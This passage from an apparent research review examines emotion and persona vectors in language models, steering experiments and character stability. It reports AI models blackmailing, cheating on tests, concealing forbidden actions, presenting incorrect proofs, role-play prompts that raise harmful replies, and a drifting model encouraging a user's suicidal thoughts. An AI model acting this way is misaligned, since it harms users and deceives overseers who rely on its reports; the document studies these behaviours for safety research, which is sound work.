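A better test would add the vector for only a few tokens, just as researchers stimulated mouse neurons in two-second pulses, and then observe the model's behavior. Persistence would matter if blackmail increased only when the steering continued, but not if a short pulse just before the decision had nearly the same effect.

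Unsteered runs avoid the problem because no experimenter kept the emotion active. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings, both in the prompt and at the colon before the reply.

This is modest support. All 50 runs of a version start from identical text, so the reading before the reply is the same in each and cannot explain why only some ended in blackmail. That leaves only six data points, one per version, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A more threatening prompt could also raise both the reading and the rate of blackmail without one causing the other. Readings taken during the replies do vary between runs, but they include the tokens in which the model was already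 planning the blackmail.

An experiment on preferences comes closer to testing a brief emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into spreadsheets or helping someone commit fraud. They added an emotion vector only at the tokens that described certain activities, then let the model choose. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale normally used in chess, a 212-point gain raises an even chance of winning to 77%.

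The steering ended before the model made its choice, so it must have affected that choice through the keys and values of the steered tokens. As with the rat and its lever, a brief emotion changed a later choice. But the steering was ten times as strong as in the main blackmail comparison, and stating a preference a few words later is a much smaller matter than blackmail.

Goldenberg and Gross require an emotion to do more than affect the output. They argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for long enough to shape a whole episode. They say that Claude's emotion vectors do nothing like this, because the structure of the computation is the same for every token. Although that structure is fixed, adding a vector to the activations changes the queries and keys in later layers, which can change the attention weights and so which earlier tokens the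 model draws on. A good test of the claim would be whether steering with "afraid" makes a model attend more to threats and less to everything else, and this change would not have to outlast the episode.

### Emotion vectors in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated the work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 27B before any post-training. Hollowell generated a new set of 205,200 stories and followed the original procedure as closely as its description allowed.

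The 171 vectors differed most along a direction corresponding to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, as in Claude. This direction accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and an emotion's position along it correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude). The second direction corresponded to arousal, or how intense an emotion is (r = 0.67). But this correlation depended on using the full list of emotions and the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

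In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared six Gemma 2 models of three sizes, with and without post-training. The valence correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six. Hollowell also fitted a simple linear map from one model's vectors to another's, using four-fifths of the emotions, and tested it on the rest. For every pair of models, the typical left-out emotion's mapped vector was closer to the other model's vector for the same emotion than to its vector for any other emotion.

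Other model families gave similar results for valence but not for arousal. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak valence correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Arousal correlations reached 0.41 to 0.45 with stories Gemma wrote, but no more than 0.21 with stories Apertus wrote. The lower figure reflects the stories as much as the models that read them.

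The individual emotions were less distinct than the 171 labels suggest. When Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten families, about a third of the assignments changed with the sorting program's random starting point. Hollowell also searched ordinary documents for the passages where each vector's activity peaked. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear-related vectors had 320 entries in total but only 72 different peaks, many of them in descriptions of bodily signs of fear. Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector for a racing heart.

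A reading at one token can also be misleading. About 53% of the emotion vectors peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". For random directions the figure was 66%, so the emotion vectors picked out meaningful words more often than chance would. They reliably found emotional passages, but not the exact word that made a passage emotional.

Smaller models differ more from Claude. In Claude, opposite emotions such as "happy" and "sad" have opposed vectors, but Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found no small model where this was true. This may be partly because all activations in these models point in roughly similar directions. The follow-up *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the extraction method, its settings and the numerical precision all affected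 the results.

The evidence that steering changes behavior in open models is much weaker. In Jeong's experiments, an independent emotion classifier detected the intended change of tone in 37 of 40 cases, but a change of tone is very different from blackmail. *Gemotions*, an informal project on Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail experiment with 100 runs per condition. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted.

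All these changes are in the expected direction, but even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but "calm", which eliminated blackmail in Claude, had plenty of room to lower the rate and did so by only four points.

*Under Pressure* (2026) tested steering on four forced-choice prompts. In a two-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of taking a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8%. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, both effects reversed. With so few prompts, neither result is strong evidence of how open models behave in general.

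### Emotions as a shorter description

A model's weights and full context determine the probability of every next token, so attributing an emotion to the model, whether lasting or brief, cannot improve a forecast that uses all of that information. A psychological term can only help by summarizing the information in a form people can use.

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) defends this kind of explanation using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a simple rule. Anyone can predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell at every step. But it is much quicker to notice a "glider", a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, and predict where it will be later, although the prediction fails if the glider runs into something. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter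 than a list of every cell, and beliefs and desires are real because they allow similarly short descriptions of people.

An emotion in a language model could meet this standard without lasting. Suppose a developer wants to predict four kinds of misbehavior in ten kinds of situation. Predicting each combination separately requires 40 rates. If the rate of each misbehavior depends only on whether the model is desperate, the developer needs just 18 numbers: the chance of desperation in each of the ten situations, and the rate of each misbehavior with and without it.

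The shorter description also applies to new situations. If the model cheats in 30% of runs when desperate and 5% when not, and a probe shows that it is desperate in half its runs in an eleventh situation, the developer can predict a cheating rate of 17.5% in that situation (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) without measuring how often it cheats there.

This works only if desperation has much the same effects wherever it occurs. The results from Claude offer some support for this. The "desperate" vector became active when tests failed, when Claude faced losing its abilities, and when its token budget was running low, and adding the vector increased both blackmail and cheating. A proper test would estimate the 18 numbers from some situations and use them to predict behavior in others. The blurred categories in Gemma suggest that such a description may need far fewer than 171 emotions.

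A probe may also help a developer who can read the entire transcript. An unsteered model's desperation could in principle be calculated from the text, but a human reader can easily miss it. On the list-summing task, the model cheated while its writing stayed composed, which shows why a probe reading might be useful, although the researchers had added the desperation by steering.

Even if a short description works, "desperate" may be the wrong one. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. Emotion vectors would then pick up these features indirectly, because people use emotional language to describe situations. Replacing "desperate" with "has run out of legitimate options" in the developer's table would not change any of the 18 numbers.

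Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In some experiments, steering the model with positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it with negative emotions made it take fewer. A vector for the trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia", which is easier to explain if both put the model into a situation that calls for care. The report also describes desperation rising before the model cheated. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, "desperate" fell and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

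Some of this is compatible with an explanation based on emotions. People also feel relieved after talking themselves into a bad answer, and the finding that "happy" and "sad" both reduce blackmail had already shown that valence alone does not predict misbehavior. But Peiris is right that an account becomes hard to refute if it can assign a different emotion to every new case. It also stops being a shorter description, since each extra emotion adds to the numbers the developer has to estimate.

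The two accounts make different predictions about episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In its report, Anthropic analyzed these episodes with a different tool and found internal features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the same episodes. If the probe readings didn't change while the concealment features were active, a developer who monitored only for desperation would miss the deception.

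## The view that trained character does the explaining

If the coding agent cuts corners just as often in conversations that start with the spreadsheets, then neither its failures at debugging nor any state they caused explains the corner-cutting. The remaining explanation is a tendency that training produced in the weights.

The best evidence for this view comes from new conversations, where nothing earlier can have left the model desperate or calm unless a program saved notes from previous ones. If a model behaves consistently across thousands of new conversations, and differently from other models given the same messages, the cause must lie in its weights. Anthropic reports such differences on its Alignment Science Blog. Across more than 300,000 queries that forced models to trade one value off against another, each model showed a distinct pattern of priorities.

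The opening message of a fresh conversation can still evoke an emotional state. Every run of the blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a fresh conversation, but every run included the emails about the planned replacement, which could have made the model "desperate" each time. Consistent behavior is therefore better evidence of character when the opening messages have little in common.

### Choosing one character from many

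Marks and colleagues explain where a consistent character could come from. A pretrained model can already write a huge range of characters, and in their view post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs a prompt x with a reply y, one can ask what sort of character would give that reply, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, expresses the idea:

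P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) · P(c) / Σ P(y | x, c′) · P(c′)

Here c is one possible character, and the sum runs over all possible characters c′. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is a careful engineer with 90% probability and a saboteur with 10%. Without being asked, the engineer writes insecure code 1% of the time and the saboteur 30%. One example of unrequested insecure code then raises the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur from 10% to 77%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps as teaching material, the engineer might supply it 90% of the time and the saboteur 95%, and the probability would rise only to 10.5%.

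Training adjusts weights in small steps and follows this rule only loosely, but real models show both effects. After training on insecure code, models have expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same kind of training did not have this broad effect. A leftover state seems unlikely to explain these results, since the models were tested in new conversations about other subjects.

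Marks and colleagues explain emotional language in the same way. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward expressions of distress or joy, and think it more likely that the model predicts how a human in the Assistant's position would react. A different character might stay calm after five failed tests, so whether the agent despairs depends on which character the model is playing.

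But a character can have moods too. A novelist who makes a character despair in one chapter has to remember it in the next, and a reader needs to know about it to predict what the character will do. Persona selection therefore explains why this Assistant is prone to desperation without showing that the desperation has no effect. It competes with the emotional explanation only if it also claims that, once we know the character and the current task, knowing what happened earlier doesn't help us predict the Assistant's behavior.

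Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. They may be right, but anyone who explains odd behavior this way needs some independent way to tell a badly portrayed character from the absence of one.

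### Persona vectors

One way to look for character independently of behavior is to measure it in the activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this with persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to traits such as "evil", "sycophancy" or a tendency to make things up. Later studies have followed the same basic procedure:

1. A language model turns a short description of the trait into pairs of opposed instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be frank with the user", along with questions likely to bring out the difference.
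2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used 40 for each of 53 traits.
3. Another model grades the answers. *Persona Matters* kept only those that scored at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for making sense. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes this filtering as necessary for getting a meaningful direction, since a model sometimes ignores the instruction.
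4. As with emotion vectors, the researchers average the activations over each kind of answer, then subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

The choice of instructions seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) extracted vectors for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and found that they still worked well when small open models wrote the instructions instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

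Researchers can use a persona vector v like an emotion vector, either to monitor a conversation by taking the reading h · v from the activations h, or to steer the model. They can also use it to forecast the effects of further training. Before training, a developer can compare the replies in a data set with the replies the model would have given to the same prompts:

Δ = (mean activation on the data set's replies − mean activation on the model's own replies) · v

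If Δ is large and positive for "sycophancy", training will probably make the model more sycophantic, even if no single reply looks like flattery. Reading an emotion vector during one conversation does not give a similar prediction about later conversations in general.

According to Marks and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues found that these vectors cause the corresponding behavior, and that training data, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and examples of the trait in the context all move a model along them. Marks and colleagues count this as support for persona selection, because training and prompting seem to select among the same characters. But it also means that a high reading for "sycophancy" could come from the weights or from something in the current conversation.

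The procedure also does not distinguish traits from states. Replacing the instructions "flatter the user" and "be frank" with "act desperate" and "stay calm", then following the same four steps, would produce a vector for a temporary emotion. A persona vector represents a trait only if the model's activation along it stays similar across many conversations.

### The Assistant Axis

Vectors for single traits also don't show what kind of character the traits belong to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a consultant. For every role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded the answers in which the model failed to play the role and averaged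 the activations on the rest.

The roles differed most along a single direction. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were near one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators near the other. The roles' positions along this direction were almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. When a model answered as itself, it was close to the consultants' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that end, while on the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end.

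Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation when it fully plays other roles. Moving a model along this axis changes who it claims to be. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

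The axis also supports the idea that post-training selects a character instead of inventing one. Lu and colleagues used the axis from post-trained models to steer versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pretrained. When asked to complete the sentence "My job is to", the steered models described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The Assistant seems to be partly an extension of helpful people in the training data.

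When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, the Assistant's end included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", and the opposite end included "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". "Calm" also appears in the emotion experiments, where subtracting the "calm" vector from Claude made it blackmail and cheat more often. That could mean that the Assistant became agitated, or that the model switched from playing the Assistant to playing a less scrupulous character. Measuring the angle between the "calm" vector and the Assistant Axis in a single model would show how far the two explanations can be separated.

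On ordinary chats, all the directions that separate characters, including the axis, accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably concerns the subject and wording of the text. However, a small part of the variation can still have a large influence on behavior.

### When the character slips

Lu and colleagues found that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. A single instruction can be enough to weaken that tie. When the researchers asked the three models harmful questions directly, 0.5% to 4.5% of the replies were harmful. When they first told the models to play a character likely to comply, such as an extremist, 65% to 89% of the replies were harmful. Steering the models toward the Assistant substantially reduced that share.

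The models also drifted without any such instruction. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of subject. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened for all three models with each of three simulated users. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

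A persona can therefore be temporary. Drift resembles a mood in that it builds up over a conversation and changes how the model responds to many things, but Lu and colleagues found little sign of the inertia that moods have. They converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

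The analysis doesn't quite establish that a practical question about software would bring a drifting model straight back to the Assistant, as this reading implies. Neighboring messages are usually similar, so a message about grief can predict the model's position partly because the whole conversation has been about grief. The user is also replying to a model that has already drifted. To detect inertia, researchers would have to check whether adding the model's previous position to the latest message improves the prediction.

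Lu and colleagues tested whether the character a model shows in one reply predicts its behavior in the next. They combined 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the later replies were harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The instruction to play the role was still in the context, so the experiment shows that a character persists while its cause is present. Distance alone was also not enough to predict what a model would do. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

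To hold the character in place, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 10 and the reading is 7, the formula adds 3v to bring it to 10. A reading of 12 is unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that moving away from the Assistant persona contributes to the harmful behavior, since capping does nothing while the model stays within its normal range.

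### How stable are the traits?

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice. The agreement between the two sets of scores is its test-retest reliability. For a language model, repeating the questionnaire in a new conversation is an easy test to pass, because the weights and the text are identical and only the random choice of tokens differs. Changing what comes before the questionnaire is more informative.

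In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models, now nearly three years old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model had a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem, then answered a 40-item questionnaire about ten personal values, such as tradition and benevolence. The researchers shuffled the answer options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like a stable value.

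When the models played no particular role, the most stable ones ranked their values similarly whatever the topic of conversation. The average correlation between topics was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, but only 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Every model with post-training was more stable than its pretrained version, as one would expect if post-training gives a model a character. For comparison, the correlation in one study of people between the ages of 20 and 28 was 0.59, but those people had eight years in which to change, while for the models only the topic changed, for example from grammar to chess.

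Role-played characters were much less stable. Kovač and colleagues told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and checked whether a character who valued tradition more than another still did so after a different conversation. Even for Mixtral, the most stable model, the correlation between conversations was only about 0.42 after three messages, and it fell to about 0.16 after 43. Each character's own ranking of values stayed fairly stable, but the characters became more like one another. Kovač and colleagues suspect that they were all drifting toward the same assistant persona because of post-training.

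This seems to conflict with the finding that long conversations pull models away from the Assistant. The topics of the conversations may explain the difference, and would then matter more than their length. Kovač and colleagues used the kind of everyday request that keeps a model close to the Assistant, while the largest drift in the later experiments came from emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature.

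More recent models also lose an assigned character over time, but their descriptions of themselves don't reveal it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, using three equivalent wordings of each instruction. They also tested the models without a role. The models' self-ratings were highly stable, both across 3,473 separate conversations and within 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. But observers' ratings of how strongly the persona came through tended to decline as the conversations went on.

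Self-descriptions already predicted choices poorly in the 2024 study. Kovač and colleagues had the Tolkien characters decide how many of ten coins to give a beggar. Characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even in the best models, so the questionnaire accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in giving. When the characters could steal or return a lost bag, their choices were barely consistent from one conversation to another, so asking about their values would have told a developer little about their honesty.

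These role-play results all concern characters created by a prompt, and training may produce more stable ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes character training as changing a model's weights to give it a stable base persona, and cites evidence that this persona holds up better than one produced by prompting or steering. Lambert adds that public research on the method is sparse and that its main trade-offs are unknown.

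### Does trained character reach new situations?

The strict view of emotion required a state to affect tasks unrelated to its cause, and the same requirement applies to traits. If a model is honest only in situations that closely resemble its training, calling it honest adds nothing to a list of those situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. They used "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptation in 22% of runs. The researchers then compared several kinds of further training:

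| Further training | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of Claude resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About as many tokens, with Claude also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of Claude advising users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to match Claude's principles | 19% |

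The second row is surprising because roughly 10,000 examples of good behavior, in scenarios much like the test, hardly changed what the model did. Persona selection may explain why. Many characters would behave well on a given occasion, including one who didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave, so an example of good behavior is weak evidence of which character the Assistant is. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence because it fits far fewer characters.

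The advice data is the best evidence that training can produce a general trait. In those conversations Claude discussed a dilemma the user faced, whereas in the honeypots Claude itself had to act, with access to someone's email and its own replacement at stake. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on imitation honeypots did not bring the same benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

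Training on text about the character also worked. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many described difficult but ordinary conversations in which an AI stayed composed or set a boundary. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results.

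Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that background knowledge can decide which character a model adopts. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models were trained on the same examples but differed in P(c), the initial probability of each character.

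A model's good character also seems to depend on the name it is given. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. The assistant in the emotion researchers' blackmail scenario was called Alex, so the high rates of blackmail may partly reflect how a fictional AI behaves when desperate, rather than how Claude does. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answers somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe.

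Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team investigates real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

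The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after trying many, and most of their experiments used two older or smaller models and a limited set of tests. They also found that training directly on imitation honeypots generalized poorly. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Lindsey's judgment covers training more generally, and real incidents can involve situations that no one thought to test.

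Lindsey's assessment is therefore the better guide to an agent whose training is unknown. Suppose a developer has seen the coding agent give scrupulous advice about honesty in business. That advice is some evidence of how the agent will report on the spreadsheets, and it might be strong evidence if the agent had the right training. But a developer who doesn't know about the training would learn more from watching the agent do a few other tedious file conversions in fresh conversations, with no failed debugging beforehand.

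## Has a lasting emotional state been found in a model?

No one has yet found convincing evidence of a lasting emotional state in the activations of an ordinary language model. The evidence is stronger for the cached context, where an emotion that researchers add artificially can keep influencing a model's choices after they stop adding it. Stored memory can certainly hold an emotional state, but only if someone writes a program to save one there.

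### Signals that follow the text

If a model had a lasting mood, a probe should keep detecting it after the text moves on to something else. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings mostly follow the text. In one transcript from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user wanted to keep young, low-income players spending on a mobile game with chance-based features. The "angry" signal stayed high while the model reasoned about the harm this would do, was somewhat lower during the refusal, and was much lower when the model offered to help with something else. In a blackmail run, the "desperate" signal was high while the model planned its threat, then dropped as it replied to an email in which the chief executive praised its work. These are only two transcripts, but the emotional signals in both were strong enough that a lasting mood should have been easy to see.

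The controlled tests had similar results. In one, good or bad news came before the sentence "We're throwing a big anniversary party". The effect of that news on the late layers' "happy" signal peaked at "throwing" and then continued at a low level.

Something about the marriage lasted for a sentence. But an anniversary party is about the marriage, so the model may have kept using the earlier news because it was still relevant. A message that moved on to a question about spreadsheets would be a much better test for a mood.

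In the texts about two people with different emotions, when a later word referred to one person, only that person's emotion became active again in the model. This suggests that the model retrieves an emotion when it is needed, rather than keeping both active throughout.

A mood also has to belong to someone, and the model has no emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant. One set of directions represents the current speaker's emotion, so it switches from the Assistant's emotion to the user's when the user's turn begins. A probe can still read the Assistant's emotion from a separate set of directions for the other speaker, which gives some continuity between turns. However, these readings also seem to reflect how the current speaker might react to the other's emotion, and the test dialogues were written to display the emotions being tested.

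### A probe for unexpressed emotion

The usual emotion vectors come from stories that openly express an emotion, so they could miss a subtler signal that the model maintains in the background. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained another probe on dialogues in which a character's words did not always reveal their emotion. A preamble to each scenario described how the character felt.

The probe was a logistic regression, which turns the activations h at a token into a probability for each emotion e:

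P(e | h) = exp(wₑ · h + bₑ) / Σ exp(wₑ′ · h + bₑ′)

Training sets the weights wₑ and the constant bₑ for each emotion, and the sum runs over all 15 emotions in the test. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues held back from training, the probe did much better than that:

| What the character did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hid the emotion | 76% |
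| Wrote a story | 76% |
| Discussed other people | 83% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 39% |

The neutral topic, which for the coding agent is the spreadsheets, matters most in judging whether a mood carries over. A mood could affect the agent's work on the spreadsheets only if it were available to the model during that work.

The other conditions contain more clues that a probe can use. A sad character may write a sad story, and a character who hides anger may sound guarded. The researchers found a separate representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when, for example, a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. A neutral topic removes most of these clues, and the probe's accuracy drops to about half.

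Even so, 39% is nearly six times the chance rate, and a weak background mood is one possible reason. Another is that each character's emotion affected the word choice of the model that wrote the dialogues. If the preamble was still in the context, attention could also have carried its description of the emotion to any later token. A stricter test would keep the neutral conversation identical and change only the emotion in the preamble.

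Sofroniew and colleagues had doubts about the probe too. Its readings were very low on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognizable emotional content. The original emotion vectors had passed a similar check. The new probe may simply have learned quirks of its training dialogues.

This failure doesn't rule out a lasting state. A logistic regression can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose two activations are each equally likely to be positive or negative, but have the same sign when a character is desperate and opposite signs when the character is calm. No weighted sum of the two can separate the conditions, although their product can. A more flexible probe might find such a pattern, but it would also learn quirks of its training data more easily.

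As Sofroniew and colleagues point out, the state could also be in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where a probe of the current activations would miss it.

### What lasts for 400 tokens

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* seems to show the kind of persistence that Claude lacks. Its probe, a small neural network, could still identify the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into replies by Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. Anger and fear lasted longest. Joy, surprise, and disgust faded quickly, even though the models represented disgust much like anger.

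The researchers attribute these differences to how an assistant is trained to reply. The assistant stays soothing, explanatory or sympathetic for a long time with an angry or frightened user, but with a happy user it says it is glad and moves on. If this is right, the network may have been detecting the tone of the reply rather than an emotion the model had picked up from the user.

Another result in the same paper supports this reading. When the user was angry, only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies and 16% of LLaMA's expressed anger. Anger still left one of the longest-lasting signals, so the signal probably wasn't the model's own anger.

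The network could also have been picking up the model's memory of the user's message. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examined attention in a version of the same LLaMA model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. While the model wrote its reply, it gave each emotional token in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as each of the other tokens. Attention weights alone don't establish that the extra attention affected the reply.

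A simple control would test whether the signal reflects the tone of the reply or memory of the user's message. Researchers could delete the message, run the model on the reply alone, and retrain the network. If the network did just as well, the words of the reply would be enough to explain the signal.

A slow fade is also normal for signals that have nothing to do with emotion. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two small models using sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into thousands of features, ideally one for each recognizable concept. They measured how much of a feature's signal remained τ tokens after it became active:

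R(τ) = (average reading τ tokens later − overall average) / (average reading when active − overall average)

An R of 1 means the whole increase remains, and 0 means the reading is back to normal. R fell more slowly in real documents than in artificial ones made of sentences from different sources, so part of the persistence comes from real documents staying on a subject. Most features faded quickly, but a small group lasted much longer, and these were good indicators of the current subject.

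An emotional signal that stays high throughout an angry exchange may therefore be no more like a mood than a "cooking" signal that stays high throughout a recipe. The signal would be better evidence of a mood if it stayed high after the subject changed. Peiris makes a related point about Claude Mythos Preview's attempt to prove something unprovable. The emotion readings changed whenever the situation did, for example when the model committed to an approach or when something briefly threatened it. If an agent's "desperate" reading stays high for an hour, that may only mean the agent was stuck the whole time.

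### Traces in the cached context

*MEMENTO* (2026) describes an exception to the rule that the key-value cache contains no information beyond the text. A model writes short summaries of its reasoning, and the software then hides the reasoning but keeps the summaries' keys and values. The model computed those keys and values while it could still attend to the full reasoning, so they contain information that the summaries' words don't. Recomputing them from the visible text alone removes that information.

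The same could happen to the coding agent. If its software dropped the log of failed tests but kept the keys and values of later tokens, the failures could still influence the agent.

To find out whether an emotion can last in the cache, researchers can steer a model briefly and look for effects after the steering stops. But a lasting effect could come from either a hidden state or the words the model has written since. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), brief steering near the start affected how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning, and this effect might have come from either source.

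Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated these two possibilities with an experiment on imaginary places:

1. Without any steering, a model wrote six short descriptions of each of two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2.
2. The researchers ran the model over this text again and added a vector for positive or negative emotion, but only during the turns about one of the zones. This changed the keys and values without changing a word.
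3. They stopped steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

They measured the model's preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and compared it with the preference when the model read the same text without steering. In OLMo-2-32B, more positive steering made the model favor the steered zone more, and more negative steering had the opposite effect. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the pattern reversed. They found robust effects in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

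This is the best evidence so far that emotional information can last in a model without appearing in the text, but it is not evidence of a mood. A mood would make both zones more attractive or both less attractive. If it raised both log probabilities by the same amount, m would stay the same. The experiment can only detect an emotion attached more to one zone than to the other.

The emotion was also not specific to the model itself. Steering descriptions of visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering descriptions of its own visits did, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. When both visitors appeared in one conversation, steering the model's own visits had a somewhat larger effect. But steering also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it affected the model's own choice. The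 model seems to have stored something like "Zone K7 is pleasant", much as the hens may have remembered where they were sprayed.

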